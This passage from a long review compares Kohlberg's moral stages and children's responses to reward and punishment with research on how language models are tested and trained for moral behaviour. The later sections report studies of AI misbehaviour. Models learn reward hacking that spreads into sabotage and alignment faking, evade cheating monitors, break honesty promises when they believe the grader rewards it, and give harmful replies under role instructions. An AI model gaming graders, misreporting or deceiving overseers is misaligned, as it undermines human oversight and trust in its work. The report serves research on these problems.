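- *Conventional, stage 3 (being good in other people's eyes)*: Yes, because any loving husband would.
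- *Conventional, stage 4 (law and social order)*: No. If everyone with a good excuse broke the law, nobody could rely on it.
- *Postconventional, stage 5 (rights and the social contract)*: Yes. We have property laws to protect people, and a person's right to live comes before the druggist's profit.
- *Postconventional, stage 6 (universal principles)*: Yes, and he should do it for a stranger too. Anyone who didn't know whether they would be the druggist or the patient would agree that life comes first.

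A person's stage depends on the reason they give, not on their verdict. Someone at stage 4 could also say that Heinz should steal the drug, because he made a vow when he married. Kohlberg claimed that people reason mostly at one stage whatever the dilemma, that they move through the stages in order without skipping any, and that each stage is morally better than the one before. The last claim is philosophical, and he knew philosophers would object to it. He called one essay "From Is to Ought: How to Commit the Naturalistic Fallacy and Get Away with ...".

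### Whether the stages come in order

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) interviewed 58 boys from Kohlberg's original study every three or four years for twenty years. Nobody skipped a stage. Scores fell from one interview to the next in only about 4% of cases, no more than scoring errors would explain. About two-thirds of a typical person's reasoning was at a single stage, and nearly all the rest was at the stage next to it. Few of the men ever reached stage 5. None clearly reached stage 6, and Kohlberg's group dropped it from the scoring manual.

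This is impressive, but Kohlberg's group had rewritten the scoring rules after an earlier version seemed to show some of the boys falling back to lower stages when they went to college. The group based the new rules partly on interviews from the same study. Researchers who expect to find an order and can revise their definitions until the exceptions disappear are more likely to find one. The scorers didn't know whose interview they were reading, which protects against favouritism in scoring but not against bias in the rules.

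Turiel (1966) tested the order of Kohlberg's stages by experiment. He interviewed boys of twelve and thirteen to find their main stages. An experimenter then acted out new dilemmas with them and gave advice based on reasoning one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above. A control group got no advice. When Turiel interviewed the boys again, those who had heard reasoning one stage above their own had moved furthest towards what they heard. Reasoning two stages above had little effect. This suggests that children don't simply copy the adults around them, since the distance between stages mattered so much. Kohlberg also found, according to tutor2u, that children who heard the views of a child one stage ahead tended to prefer them to their own. But the changes in Turiel's experiment were small, and he tried to produce them in a single session.

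### Care, convention, culture and conduct

All of Kohlberg's original subjects were male. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that, as a result, his scale treats one way of thinking about morality, in terms of rights and justice, as the only mature one. She compared two eleven-year-olds. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy said that Heinz shouldn't steal it, but should talk to the druggist or find a way to borrow the money. Amy worried that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might get sick again and have nobody to help her. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy scores about one stage below Jake.

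Gilligan was mostly wrong about the scores of men and women. Walker (1984) reviewed the research and found that few studies showed any difference between the sexes, and that the differences tended to disappear when the men and women had similar education and jobs. But this doesn't answer her complaint about the scale itself, which gave Amy no credit for several things she noticed and Jake missed. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, raised the same complaint about a Kohlberg-based test of AI models.

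Elliot Turiel, who ran the 1966 experiment, became one of Kohlberg's most important critics. He came to think that children treat morality and convention as separate domains from early on, whereas Kohlberg supposed that young children confuse the two. Turiel and his colleagues asked children about a school that allowed pupils to undress and another that allowed them to hit each other. Most thought the first school was entitled to its rule and the second wasn't. In Turiel's view, a moral rule concerns harm, fairness or rights and holds whatever the authorities say, while a conventional rule, such as calling teachers by their surnames, holds only where people have adopted it.

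Kohlberg's followers reply that resolving a conflict between obeying a law and saving a life is much harder than seeing that hitting is bad. They think adolescents and adults still move from conventional to postconventional thinking when they reason about how a society should be organised. That may well be true, but it's a narrower claim than Kohlberg's original one. And if Turiel is right about young children, a machine that starts with pure obedience doesn't start where children do.

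Critics also charged Kohlberg's scheme with cultural bias. Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found stages 1 to 4 nearly everywhere, in the expected order. Stage 5 was rare, and was missing from the traditional village societies in the sample. Snarey thought that scorers using Kohlberg's manual failed to recognise some mature reasoning, for example about duties to the community. So the evidence for an order is fairly good in the lower half of the scale and worst at the top, where language models score.

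People don't always do what they say is right. Blasi (1980) reviewed studies that compared moral reasoning with conduct and found that people at higher stages tended to be more honest and helpful, but that the relationship was modest. Kohlberg accepted that reasoning was only one of the things that lead to action, which gives psychologists a reason to study the others. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine mostly cares about what it will do, so a moral reasoning score that only modestly predicts conduct isn't much help.

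### Stages as a syllabus

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed an early stage-based design in 2008, in a paper for a workshop after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do about as wide a range of things as a person). Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, restate the theory, which has four stages of ethics, each resting on a level of general intelligence:

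- A *pre-ethical* system shows some empathy, but erratically, and has no consistent regard for others.
- A system with *conventional ethics* appreciates the golden rule and the idea of law and order. It empathises mainly with those who are like itself.
- A system with *mature ethics* tries to make its principles coherent, uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar cases, and also uses reason to decide when not to follow its empathy.
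- A system with *enlightened ethics* can revise its deepest beliefs, feels compassion for all sentient beings, and watches itself for lapses into earlier stages.

Goertzel and Bugaj had read Gilligan as well as Kohlberg, and in their theory a system can mature only by integrating empathy with logic. Goertzel and Pitt add that teachers should fit their lessons to the system's stage. They would not teach a machine about the abstract nature of justice until it had learned to share with its peers, because it would have nothing in its experience to connect the words to. They also say that teachers should make their own principles visible to the machine and give reasons when they reward or reproach it.

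Goertzel and Pitt's proposal is more specific than most of its kind, but it describes each stage as a list of characteristics, without a test a teacher could use to decide when the machine was ready to move on. They wrote that they intended to have human players teach game characters controlled by OpenCog, their open-source AI system. At the time, they had a set of drives running for those characters, such as maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but they had not chosen these drives to make the characters friendly. So they had not put a machine through the stages.

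They also chose not to model the machine entirely on children. Human empathy, they argued, develops from an infant's physical contact with its parents, and a machine with a plastic body or no body lacks that basis. They therefore preferred to give it an explicit hierarchy of goals, which people don't have. That seems sensible as engineering, but it gives us less reason to expect the machine to go through a child's stages.

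Another proposal came out of a competition to design EthicsNet, a planned collection of ethical data for training AI. It borrowed from Kohlberg the idea that ethics is "developmentally situated", meaning that what a learner can take in depends on how well it understands the world. Parents tell a small child always to hold hands when crossing the street and never to hit anyone, and leave the exceptions for later. An AI assistant could learn the same way from the people it works for, who would correct it as they went along. It would have to give them cues about how much it understood, so that they knew whether to correct it like a child or like an adult. The proposal didn't specify those cues, and it assumed that the assistant would want to learn norms. Like Goertzel and Pitt's plan, it was a design with no experiment.

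*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) objects to teaching a language model how to behave only after pretraining, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would train an agent in stages of increasing perceptual, mental and behavioural complexity, and teach it values suited to its abilities at each stage. A child who learns not to throw tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and people house-train a puppy before its behaviour gets complicated. Minai's goal is behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, which is about what we expect of decent people.

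Minai's paper is a position paper, so there is no system to evaluate. It also doesn't name the stages or say which values belong to which. The proposal therefore needs only the idea that simple lessons should come before hard ones, which could be true even if Kohlberg's theory is wrong. But Minai wants the early values to be so deeply ingrained that violating or erasing them would be "mentally intolerable" for the agent. In Kohlberg's theory, people advance by giving up an earlier way of reasoning for a better one. An agent that found it intolerable to question a rule it learned at stage 4 would never reach stage 5. Minai would need to say which values should stay fixed and which the agent should be able to outgrow.

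### Giving language models the test

Kohlberg-style interviews take a long time to score. In the 1970s James Rest devised a quicker method, the Defining Issues Test. A person reads a dilemma, decides what to do, and then ranks the four most important of twelve statements about what might matter. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) gives the example of Timmy, who has discovered a bug in his company's software and is also due at a friend's wedding. One statement is about whether he'll be fired if he doesn't fix the bug, and another is about whether he should follow his conscience and his loyalty to his friend.

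Each statement belongs to a stage. In the usual scoring, the top-ranked statement gets 4 points and the next three get 3, 2 and 1. The score is the percentage of points that go to postconventional statements. Someone who ranks postconventional statements first and third gets 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, or 60%.

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the test to several language models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. GPT-3 did no better than random choice, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 scored about as well as adults, and GPT-4 scored about as well as typical graduate students. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored about the same as undergraduates on a shorter version with three dilemmas, one about Heinz.

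These models are long out of date, but the studies are still a good example of how easily results like these can look like growth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are different systems with different training, and the studies did not follow a single system as it developed. Even the models that did well in Tanmay and colleagues' study did better on some dilemmas than on others.

The Defining Issues Test also has problems. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, gave it to 234 people in three age groups to try to repeat an earlier finding that the stages form an order, but found no clear evidence that they do. The test also asks people to recognise good reasons, which is easier than producing them. To catch people who pick whatever sounds impressive, Rest included a few statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. These are less likely to catch a language model, which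 has been trained on enough real moral philosophy to recognise it.

### Nearly everyone at the top

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked models to write their own answers. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz's, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. The models answered directly, or after instructions to reason step by step, or in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages. The results look very unlike the usual distribution for people:

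| Stage | Answers from models | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Every model's average stage was between 5 and 6. Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17, and GPT-4o averaged 5.22. Neither the three ways of asking nor the dilemma made a significant difference, and the averages for each dilemma ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the actions they chose. The two mostly matched, but some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4.

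Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that post-training teaches models to talk like people with mature principles, because human raters like such talk, without teaching them to reason that way. This is plausible because textbooks and websites often explain the Heinz dilemma with a model answer for each stage, and a language model has probably been trained on some of them. Even without those, a model trained on a lot of modern writing about ethics will have learned that people discuss such cases in terms of dignity and rights. A stage 6 answer from a twelve-year-old would be astonishing because the child would almost have to work it out, whereas a language model could give the same answer just because it is the most likely continuation of the text.

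But some of Kasat and colleagues' evidence is weaker than they suggest. They treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't really reasoning, but Kohlberg expected consistency and took it as evidence that the stages were real. Two answers at the same stage can also be completely different, just as two essays with the same grade can be about different subjects. The mismatch between the models' reasons and choices has a similar problem. In Kohlberg's scheme, people can defend either choice at almost any stage, so it is not obvious what makes a choice a stage 3 choice.

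The comparison with the human distribution also can't show whether these models worked their way up to principled reasoning, because a model that had done so would score 5 or 6, as they do. Kasat and colleagues concede that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to produce. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary. They also say that it scored lower, but its average of 5.33 was higher than those of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

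The best reason to distrust the scores is that they can change with the language of the test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas from school life. Nine human experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional (1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3). DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese. Four other models rose by nearly a whole level in Chinese, while most of the rest hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the cultural norms in the models' training data. That can't be the full explanation, because the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models rose and the middle one did not.

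Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues' experts placed it at the conventional level in English, with an average of 1.97, while Kasat and colleagues' automatic judge placed it well into the postconventional level, at 5.33 out of 6. The studies used different dilemmas, instructions and judges, so the results could differ without either team having made a mistake. But Kohlberg meant a stage to describe the reasoner and to stay the same when the dilemma or language changes, whereas the models' scores seem to describe particular pieces of writing.

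### What would count as development

None of this proves that machines can't develop morally. Wallach's old condition was that engineers would need a machine "able to progress developmentally". Researchers could now test for such progress, in some ways better than Kohlberg could. These tests are extrapolations from the research on children, and none of the studies above ran them.

To show that the stages come in order, researchers would have to follow a single model through its training, as Colby and colleagues followed the boys. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training. Researchers could give each copy new dilemmas that no textbook discusses and see whether self-interested reasons come first, then reasons about approval and law, and then principles. They would need to check that the early copies weren't scoring low merely because they wrote badly, and that the order of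 the stages didn't come directly from the order of the training texts.

Repeating Turiel's experiment with models would be a good test of how they move between stages. Turiel had to compare different boys, but a researcher can start with identical copies of one partly trained model. One copy would train on arguments a stage below its own, another on arguments one stage above, and a third on arguments two stages above. If models develop as Kohlberg thought children do, the copy trained on arguments one stage above should change most and use the new reasoning on dilemmas unlike those in its training. If a model picks up stage 6 as easily as stage 4, it is probably learning a style of argument.

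The change would also have to affect what the model does. A model gives up nothing by saying what Heinz should do. Vaid's faulty programming test, which an agent could pass only by cheating, is closer to a real temptation, and researchers could check whether copies with higher stage scores cheat less. People's stages predict their conduct only modestly, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect match from machines, but copies with higher scores should behave at least somewhat better.

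The little evidence there is points the other way. Jiang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-235B, with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the model's moral score in English from 2.68 to 2.81. They also told the model to play a lazy, offensive or incompetent teacher, or one who goes along with students' inappropriate requests, and then gave it messages from students, some of them emotionally fragile. The share of harmful replies rose from 68% with reasoning off to 89% with it on. For the teacher who goes along with inappropriate requests, it rose from zero to 56%. Some of the increase may just be better acting, since the model was following instructions. But Kohlberg would have expected a person who reasons from principle to refuse at least some of those roles.

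## Reward and punishment: what children and trained agents learn from them

A girl who gets a sticker every time she shares her toys might come to care whether other children have anything to play with, just get into the habit of sharing, or learn that sharing is how to get stickers. She behaves the same way in each case as long as the stickers keep coming, so nobody can tell from her sharing which lesson she learned. AI developers have the same problem, because they train language models partly by reward and want them to learn something better than how to get rewards.

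Turing's definition of a reward signal covers only which events become more likely to recur, not what the learner has learned. To find that out, a researcher has to remove the reward or change what it is given for.

### Toddlers who got paid for helping

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) rewarded some children for helping and then took the reward away. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped objects such as a pen or a paper ball, and reached for them without success. The child could help by handing the object back. The experimenter offered a third of the children a toy cube for helping, saying, "For this, you get a cube." The cubes appealed to the children because they jingled when thrown into a machine. She thanked and praised another third, and took the object from the rest without saying anything.

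Once a child had helped five times, the experimenters stopped giving cubes or praise. In the opposite corner, they also put a toy instrument that lit up and played tunes, so a child had to leave it to help. Over nine more trials, the children who had never got any response helped 89% of the time and the praised children 81%, a difference that could easily be chance. The children who had got cubes helped only 53% of the time.

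If people already like doing something, a reward can replace their own reason for doing it, so they have less reason to carry on when the reward stops. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers help because they find helping rewarding in itself, and that giving them rewards for it can weaken this motive.

A simpler explanation is that the children given cubes had come to expect them and were disappointed when the cubes stopped. The praised children lost their praise too, yet they helped about as much as children who had received neither. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although toddlers may miss praise less than a jingling cube. The experiment was also small, with twelve children in each group, and the children given cubes still helped more often than not. Every child in the second phase had already helped five times,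 and Warneken and Tomasello accept that material rewards might do some good with children who have little inclination to help.

Other research mostly supports this finding. Warneken and Tomasello cite an earlier study that found the effect in schoolchildren, and *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extended it to sharing in which the child gives something up. A replication with four-year-olds, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is weak evidence either way, because the relevant measure is whether children helped less often, and only two of the twelve rewarded toddlers in the original experiment stopped completely.

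The biscuit-sharing robot from the start of this report had no motive to share before its designer rewarded it, so the reward had nothing to undermine. If the designer stops the rewards but the program keeps learning, its estimate for sharing falls by a tenth with every unrewarded attempt, until even a small advantage in keeping the biscuit outweighs it. If the designer also turns learning off, the robot will go on sharing indefinitely. Developers usually release language models with learning turned off, meaning that their internal numbers are fixed. A released model can go on behaving well without reward, so its continued good behavior doesn't show whether it values behaving well.

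### Explaining the harm

The experimenter with the cubes never told the children why picking up a pen was good, and punishment often leaves out the reason too. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman, who studied how parents discipline their children, distinguished *power assertion* from *induction*. Power assertion includes threats, force and taking away privileges, while in induction a parent points out how the child has hurt someone else. If a boy pushes his friend off a swing, a parent who asserts power might say, "Do that again and we're going home," while one who uses induction might say, "Look, he's crying. It hurt him when you pushed him."

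Hoffman thought the threat directs the boy's attention to himself and what might happen to him, which gives him a reason not to push people while his parents are watching. The explanation directs his attention to his friend. If other people's distress upsets him, as it does most young children, his friend's distress will upset him, and realising that he caused it will make him feel guilty. After many such episodes, Hoffman suggested, the child remembers the message but forgets who delivered it, so it seems to be his own idea. This theory of internalisation explains how a learner can stop depending on a teacher's word, which the machine in Turing's homework example never does.

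Hoffman thought parents sometimes had to use power, because a child in a temper may not listen until someone makes him stop. But too much pressure leaves the child too frightened or angry to take in the explanation.

Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) tested the idea with American seventh-graders. In middle-class families, the children of mothers who often used induction and seldom asserted power did better on several measures of moral development. In poorer families, Hoffman and Saltzstein found few such relationships. Even the middle-class result is only a correlation, and the children could have influenced how their mothers disciplined them. It's easier to reason with a child who already feels bad about what he did, and parents may resort to threats with a child who doesn't.

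Like power assertion, a training score doesn't include a reason. But language models can produce reasons, and a developer can make the score depend on them. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a model for moral reasoning in line with a chosen ethical theory. On dilemmas not used in training, the model trained on duty-based ethics raised its score for agreeing with that theory from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training on utilitarianism also worked, but training on virtue ethics did not. This method still falls short of induction. A parent who says "he's crying" gives the child a fact about another person and relies on the child to care about it. *MoralReason* rewards reasons of an approved type, and a model could learn to produce those without caring about anything.

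### An aversion to the act itself

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a theory in which reward and punishment can produce something like a moral conviction. He borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning between two ways to choose an action. A *model-based* learner uses a model of how the world works to predict what each action would lead to, then picks the action with the best outcome. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action, based on how that action has turned out before, and picks the action with the highest value without predicting what it would lead to. The biscuit robot is model-free because it stores only one number for sharing and one for keeping.

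Cushman thought people use both model-free learning, which attaches value to actions themselves, and model-based learning, which judges actions by their expected outcomes. A small child who hits others gets scolded, gets hit back and sees people cry. Her model-free system gradually attaches a negative value to hitting, until hitting feels bad whether or not she expects anything bad to follow. On this account, she doesn't refrain from hitting to avoid punishment, even though punishment helped produce the feeling.

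This would explain a well-known pattern in moral judgment. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five, even though the outcomes are the same. Most of us learned as children that pushing people turns out badly, and hardly anyone has learned this about pulling levers. Cushman and colleagues had also asked volunteers to carry out pretend attacks, such as hitting an artificial leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew they weren't hurting anyone, but they showed more stress, measured by the constriction of their blood vessels, than when they watched someone else do the same thing.

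If Cushman is right, a learner trained by reward doesn't have to end up pursuing reward. That is encouraging, but the learner becomes averse to a type of action, not to the harm that makes the action wrong. The aversion can therefore be strong where there is no harm, as with the artificial leg, and missing where the harm comes about in an unfamiliar way. It also depends on the child already minding other people's tears, which the theory takes for granted.

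### Putting morality into the score

The simplest way to use reward to teach a machine morality is to add a moral term to whatever else it gets rewarded for:

total reward = payoff + moral term

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

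Tennant and colleagues had their agents play the game repeatedly, with a moral term that subtracts 3 points if an agent defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. These are the agent's rewards for the current round, with and without the penalty:

| Agent's choice | If the other player cooperates now | If the other player defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no penalty | 4 | 1 |
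| Defect, with penalty | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The penalty for defecting applies only if the other player cooperated last time. Cooperating is then better by 2 points, whatever the other player does this time. Otherwise, defecting is still better by 1 point. So the penalty discourages players from betraying someone who has just treated them well, a rule that most people would recognise as fair. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough, because without a penalty, defecting in this game always scores exactly 1 point more than cooperating.

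Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, to play the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied the agent's previous move. They called the two choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't repeat what it had read about the game. Agents that received only the game's payoffs learned to defect. Agents that received only the penalty for betraying a cooperator almost never did so, and they cooperated more in general, although the reward gave them nothing for cooperating. Agents that received both the payoffs and the penalty cooperated about half the time, but they too avoided betraying cooperators. Agents given a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' points, learned to cooperate. Some agents were trained first on the selfish payoffs and then on a moral reward, and in later tests they played much like agents that had never been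 selfish.

Tennant and colleagues also tested these agents on other games. The agents trained on the penalty kept to their rule. The utilitarian agents cooperated almost whatever happened, even in a game where the players get the highest total by defecting. They had learned to value cooperation itself, not the higher total that had made it worthwhile. In this they look very much like Cushman's model-free learners, though Tennant and colleagues don't draw that comparison. The agents had even attached the value partly to the words, since they couldn't adjust properly when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2".

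Tennant and colleagues call the moral term an "intrinsic" reward, but Warneken and Tomasello mean something different by intrinsic motivation. The toddlers had their own reason to help, separate from the cubes they were given. In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, the designers chose both the payoff and the penalty and combined them into a single number before training. If defecting brings a payoff of 4 and a moral penalty of 3, the model receives only the total of 1 and cannot separate the two.

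Adding the two together also lets a large enough reward outweigh the moral penalty. If betraying a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 4, a penalty of 3 wouldn't prevent it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested existing language models in similar games and found that they often abandoned moral behaviour when it lowered their payoff. One alternative is to rank moral norms and score them separately from success at the task. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in 98 trolley-style problems. In one, the agent can let five people die, divert the trolley so that three die, or push one person onto the track. If the norm against pushing people ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, the scoring formula gives it 200 times the weight. Diverting the trolley then scores 0.997 out of 1, doing nothing scores 0.995, and pushing scores 0.004, so no number of lives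 saved can make up for pushing someone. Standard methods for training agents under safety constraints did poorly on these problems. Ranking stops a large reward from outweighing a moral norm, but somebody has to decide the order of the norms beforehand, so the approach is again top-down.

### Approval as a reward

In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas describes a gridworld (a simple simulated environment made of squares) in which an agent learns by itself to balance making money against dealing fairly, as people do in economists' experiments. In a typical experiment, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. People often turn down unfair offers, so they evidently put some value on fairness. Haas argues that if human moral thinking is itself a kind of reward learning, engineers can use psychologists'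 findings about it to build machines. This is one of the few proposals whose theory depends on the comparison with people, but it is still only a proposal, and an agent that made the same trade-offs as people might not make them for the same reasons.

In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed training robots in a way closer to how children are brought up. They thought machine ethicists spent too much time on dilemmas that people can't agree on, and that a robot should first learn what the people around it find socially acceptable. It would learn this from social rewards such as approval. They did not think ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough, and suggested giving the robot something like needs, which would connect the rewards to goals it could pursue and communicate. Their paper is a research plan and does not report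 training a robot this way.

The toddler experiment gives their plan some support, because praise, unlike the cubes, did not reduce helping. But those children were already inclined to help, and Warneken and Tomasello suggest that praise endorses that inclination instead of supplying a different motive. A robot that behaves well only because it needs approval has no other motive for praise to endorse. It may learn that people also approve of flattery and of work with mistakes they don't notice.

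### Cheating that spreads

Language models already learn from something like approval, but human raters and automated graders make mistakes, so they sometimes reward cheating. One might expect a model that learns to cheat on programming tests to change in no other way.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much broader misbehavior. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be better aligned than it was, and sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded. After further safety training on ordinary conversations,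 the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent.

The wider misconduct largely disappeared when MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, and the reward for cheating was the same, but the context was different. Under the original instructions, cheating was something a dishonest assistant would do, so training made the model more like a dishonest assistant. Once cheating was allowed, an obedient assistant would do it too. Something similar may be true of people. Learning to bluff at cards doesn't usually make a boy a liar, but learning that he can get away with lying to his teachers might. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, known as inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted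 behaviour behind.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that punishing a model for detected cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Parents who rely on threats face a similar problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues use a solution that parents can't. They confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of its internal numbers, and delete those numbers after training. In their experiments, this could remove even cheats that the monitor had missed, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

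If rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, rewarding good behaviour might bring a general improvement. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small number of realistic conversations to an OpenAI model's training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When all the conversations were about health, the improvement still carried over to unrelated subjects.

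Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained the model to give bad medical advice, and its behaviour outside medicine deteriorated far less than that of a model without the beneficial training. But the comparison model had been given no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the difference. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They attribute the weaker results mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

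These are the best results so far for anyone who hopes to instil good character in a machine by reward. They show that what a model learns from reward can extend well beyond the rewarded cases, which did not happen with the utilitarian agents in Tennant and colleagues' games. But every benchmark has a grader, so a model that had learned to work out what graders reward and produce it could also have improved on most of the benchmarks.

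### Whose wishes the model follows

Højmark and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, set out to detect that. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The biscuit robot is not reward-seeking, because it does not represent a grader. A model that behaves well because its developers want it to will act the same as one that does so because the grader rewards it, until what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

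Højmark and colleagues used further training to change a model's beliefs about what its grader and the company's leadership want, because a capable model might recognise a test if it were simply told that the two want different things. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models respond to such preferences, because a model might have imitated the description. If the copy whose grader supposedly prefers honesty then behaves more honestly than the other copy, the model is following the grader.

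Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks it identified the right one each time. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete the task:

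| Point in training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early copy wasn't particularly honest either. Before it saw any of the documents, it broke the promise more often than either of its figures in the table. The main change during training was that the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly favored the grader over users and the leadership, while its preferences between users and the leadership changed comparatively little.

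The researchers also tested a version of another OpenAI model that had learned to reward hack. Its behaviour shifted towards what the grader supposedly wanted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. That fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that cheating on tests spreads to other situations.

The o3 copies were not the product that OpenAI released. Reward-seeking also isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it means that the training must matter in some way that the o3 experiment alone can't identify.

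One hypothesis is that variety matters. *Physics of RL* sets out a simple mathematical model in which each of a system's attempts at a task either involves thinking about the grader or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it does, then:

expected score = *p* × (average score when thinking about the grader) + (1 − *p*) × (average score otherwise)

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in a fraction *p* = 1% of attempts, and scores 0.8 on average when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.503. Training strengthens whatever leads to above-average scores, so *p* starts to rise. If there is only one kind of task, the model may get good at it before *p* has risen very far, and then thinking about the grader no longer offers an advantage. But if there are a thousand kinds of task, the model has to learn a thousand separate skills, whereas thinking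 about the grader may help with all of them. According to the post, several assumptions behind this analysis are unrealistic, such as that every attempt either clearly involves thinking about the grader or clearly doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces this sketch with a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests the framework on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

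Seeking reward works across many tasks, but so does honestly trying to do what people want, so varied training doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good character. A reward-seeking model gains its advantage when the grader is wrong, because it takes the points that an honest model gives up. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point about inoculation prompting, in which the instructions permit whatever the grader mistakenly rewards. A well-meaning model can then score nearly as well as one that only pursues the score, so training favours the latter less strongly.

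### A score is not a sticker

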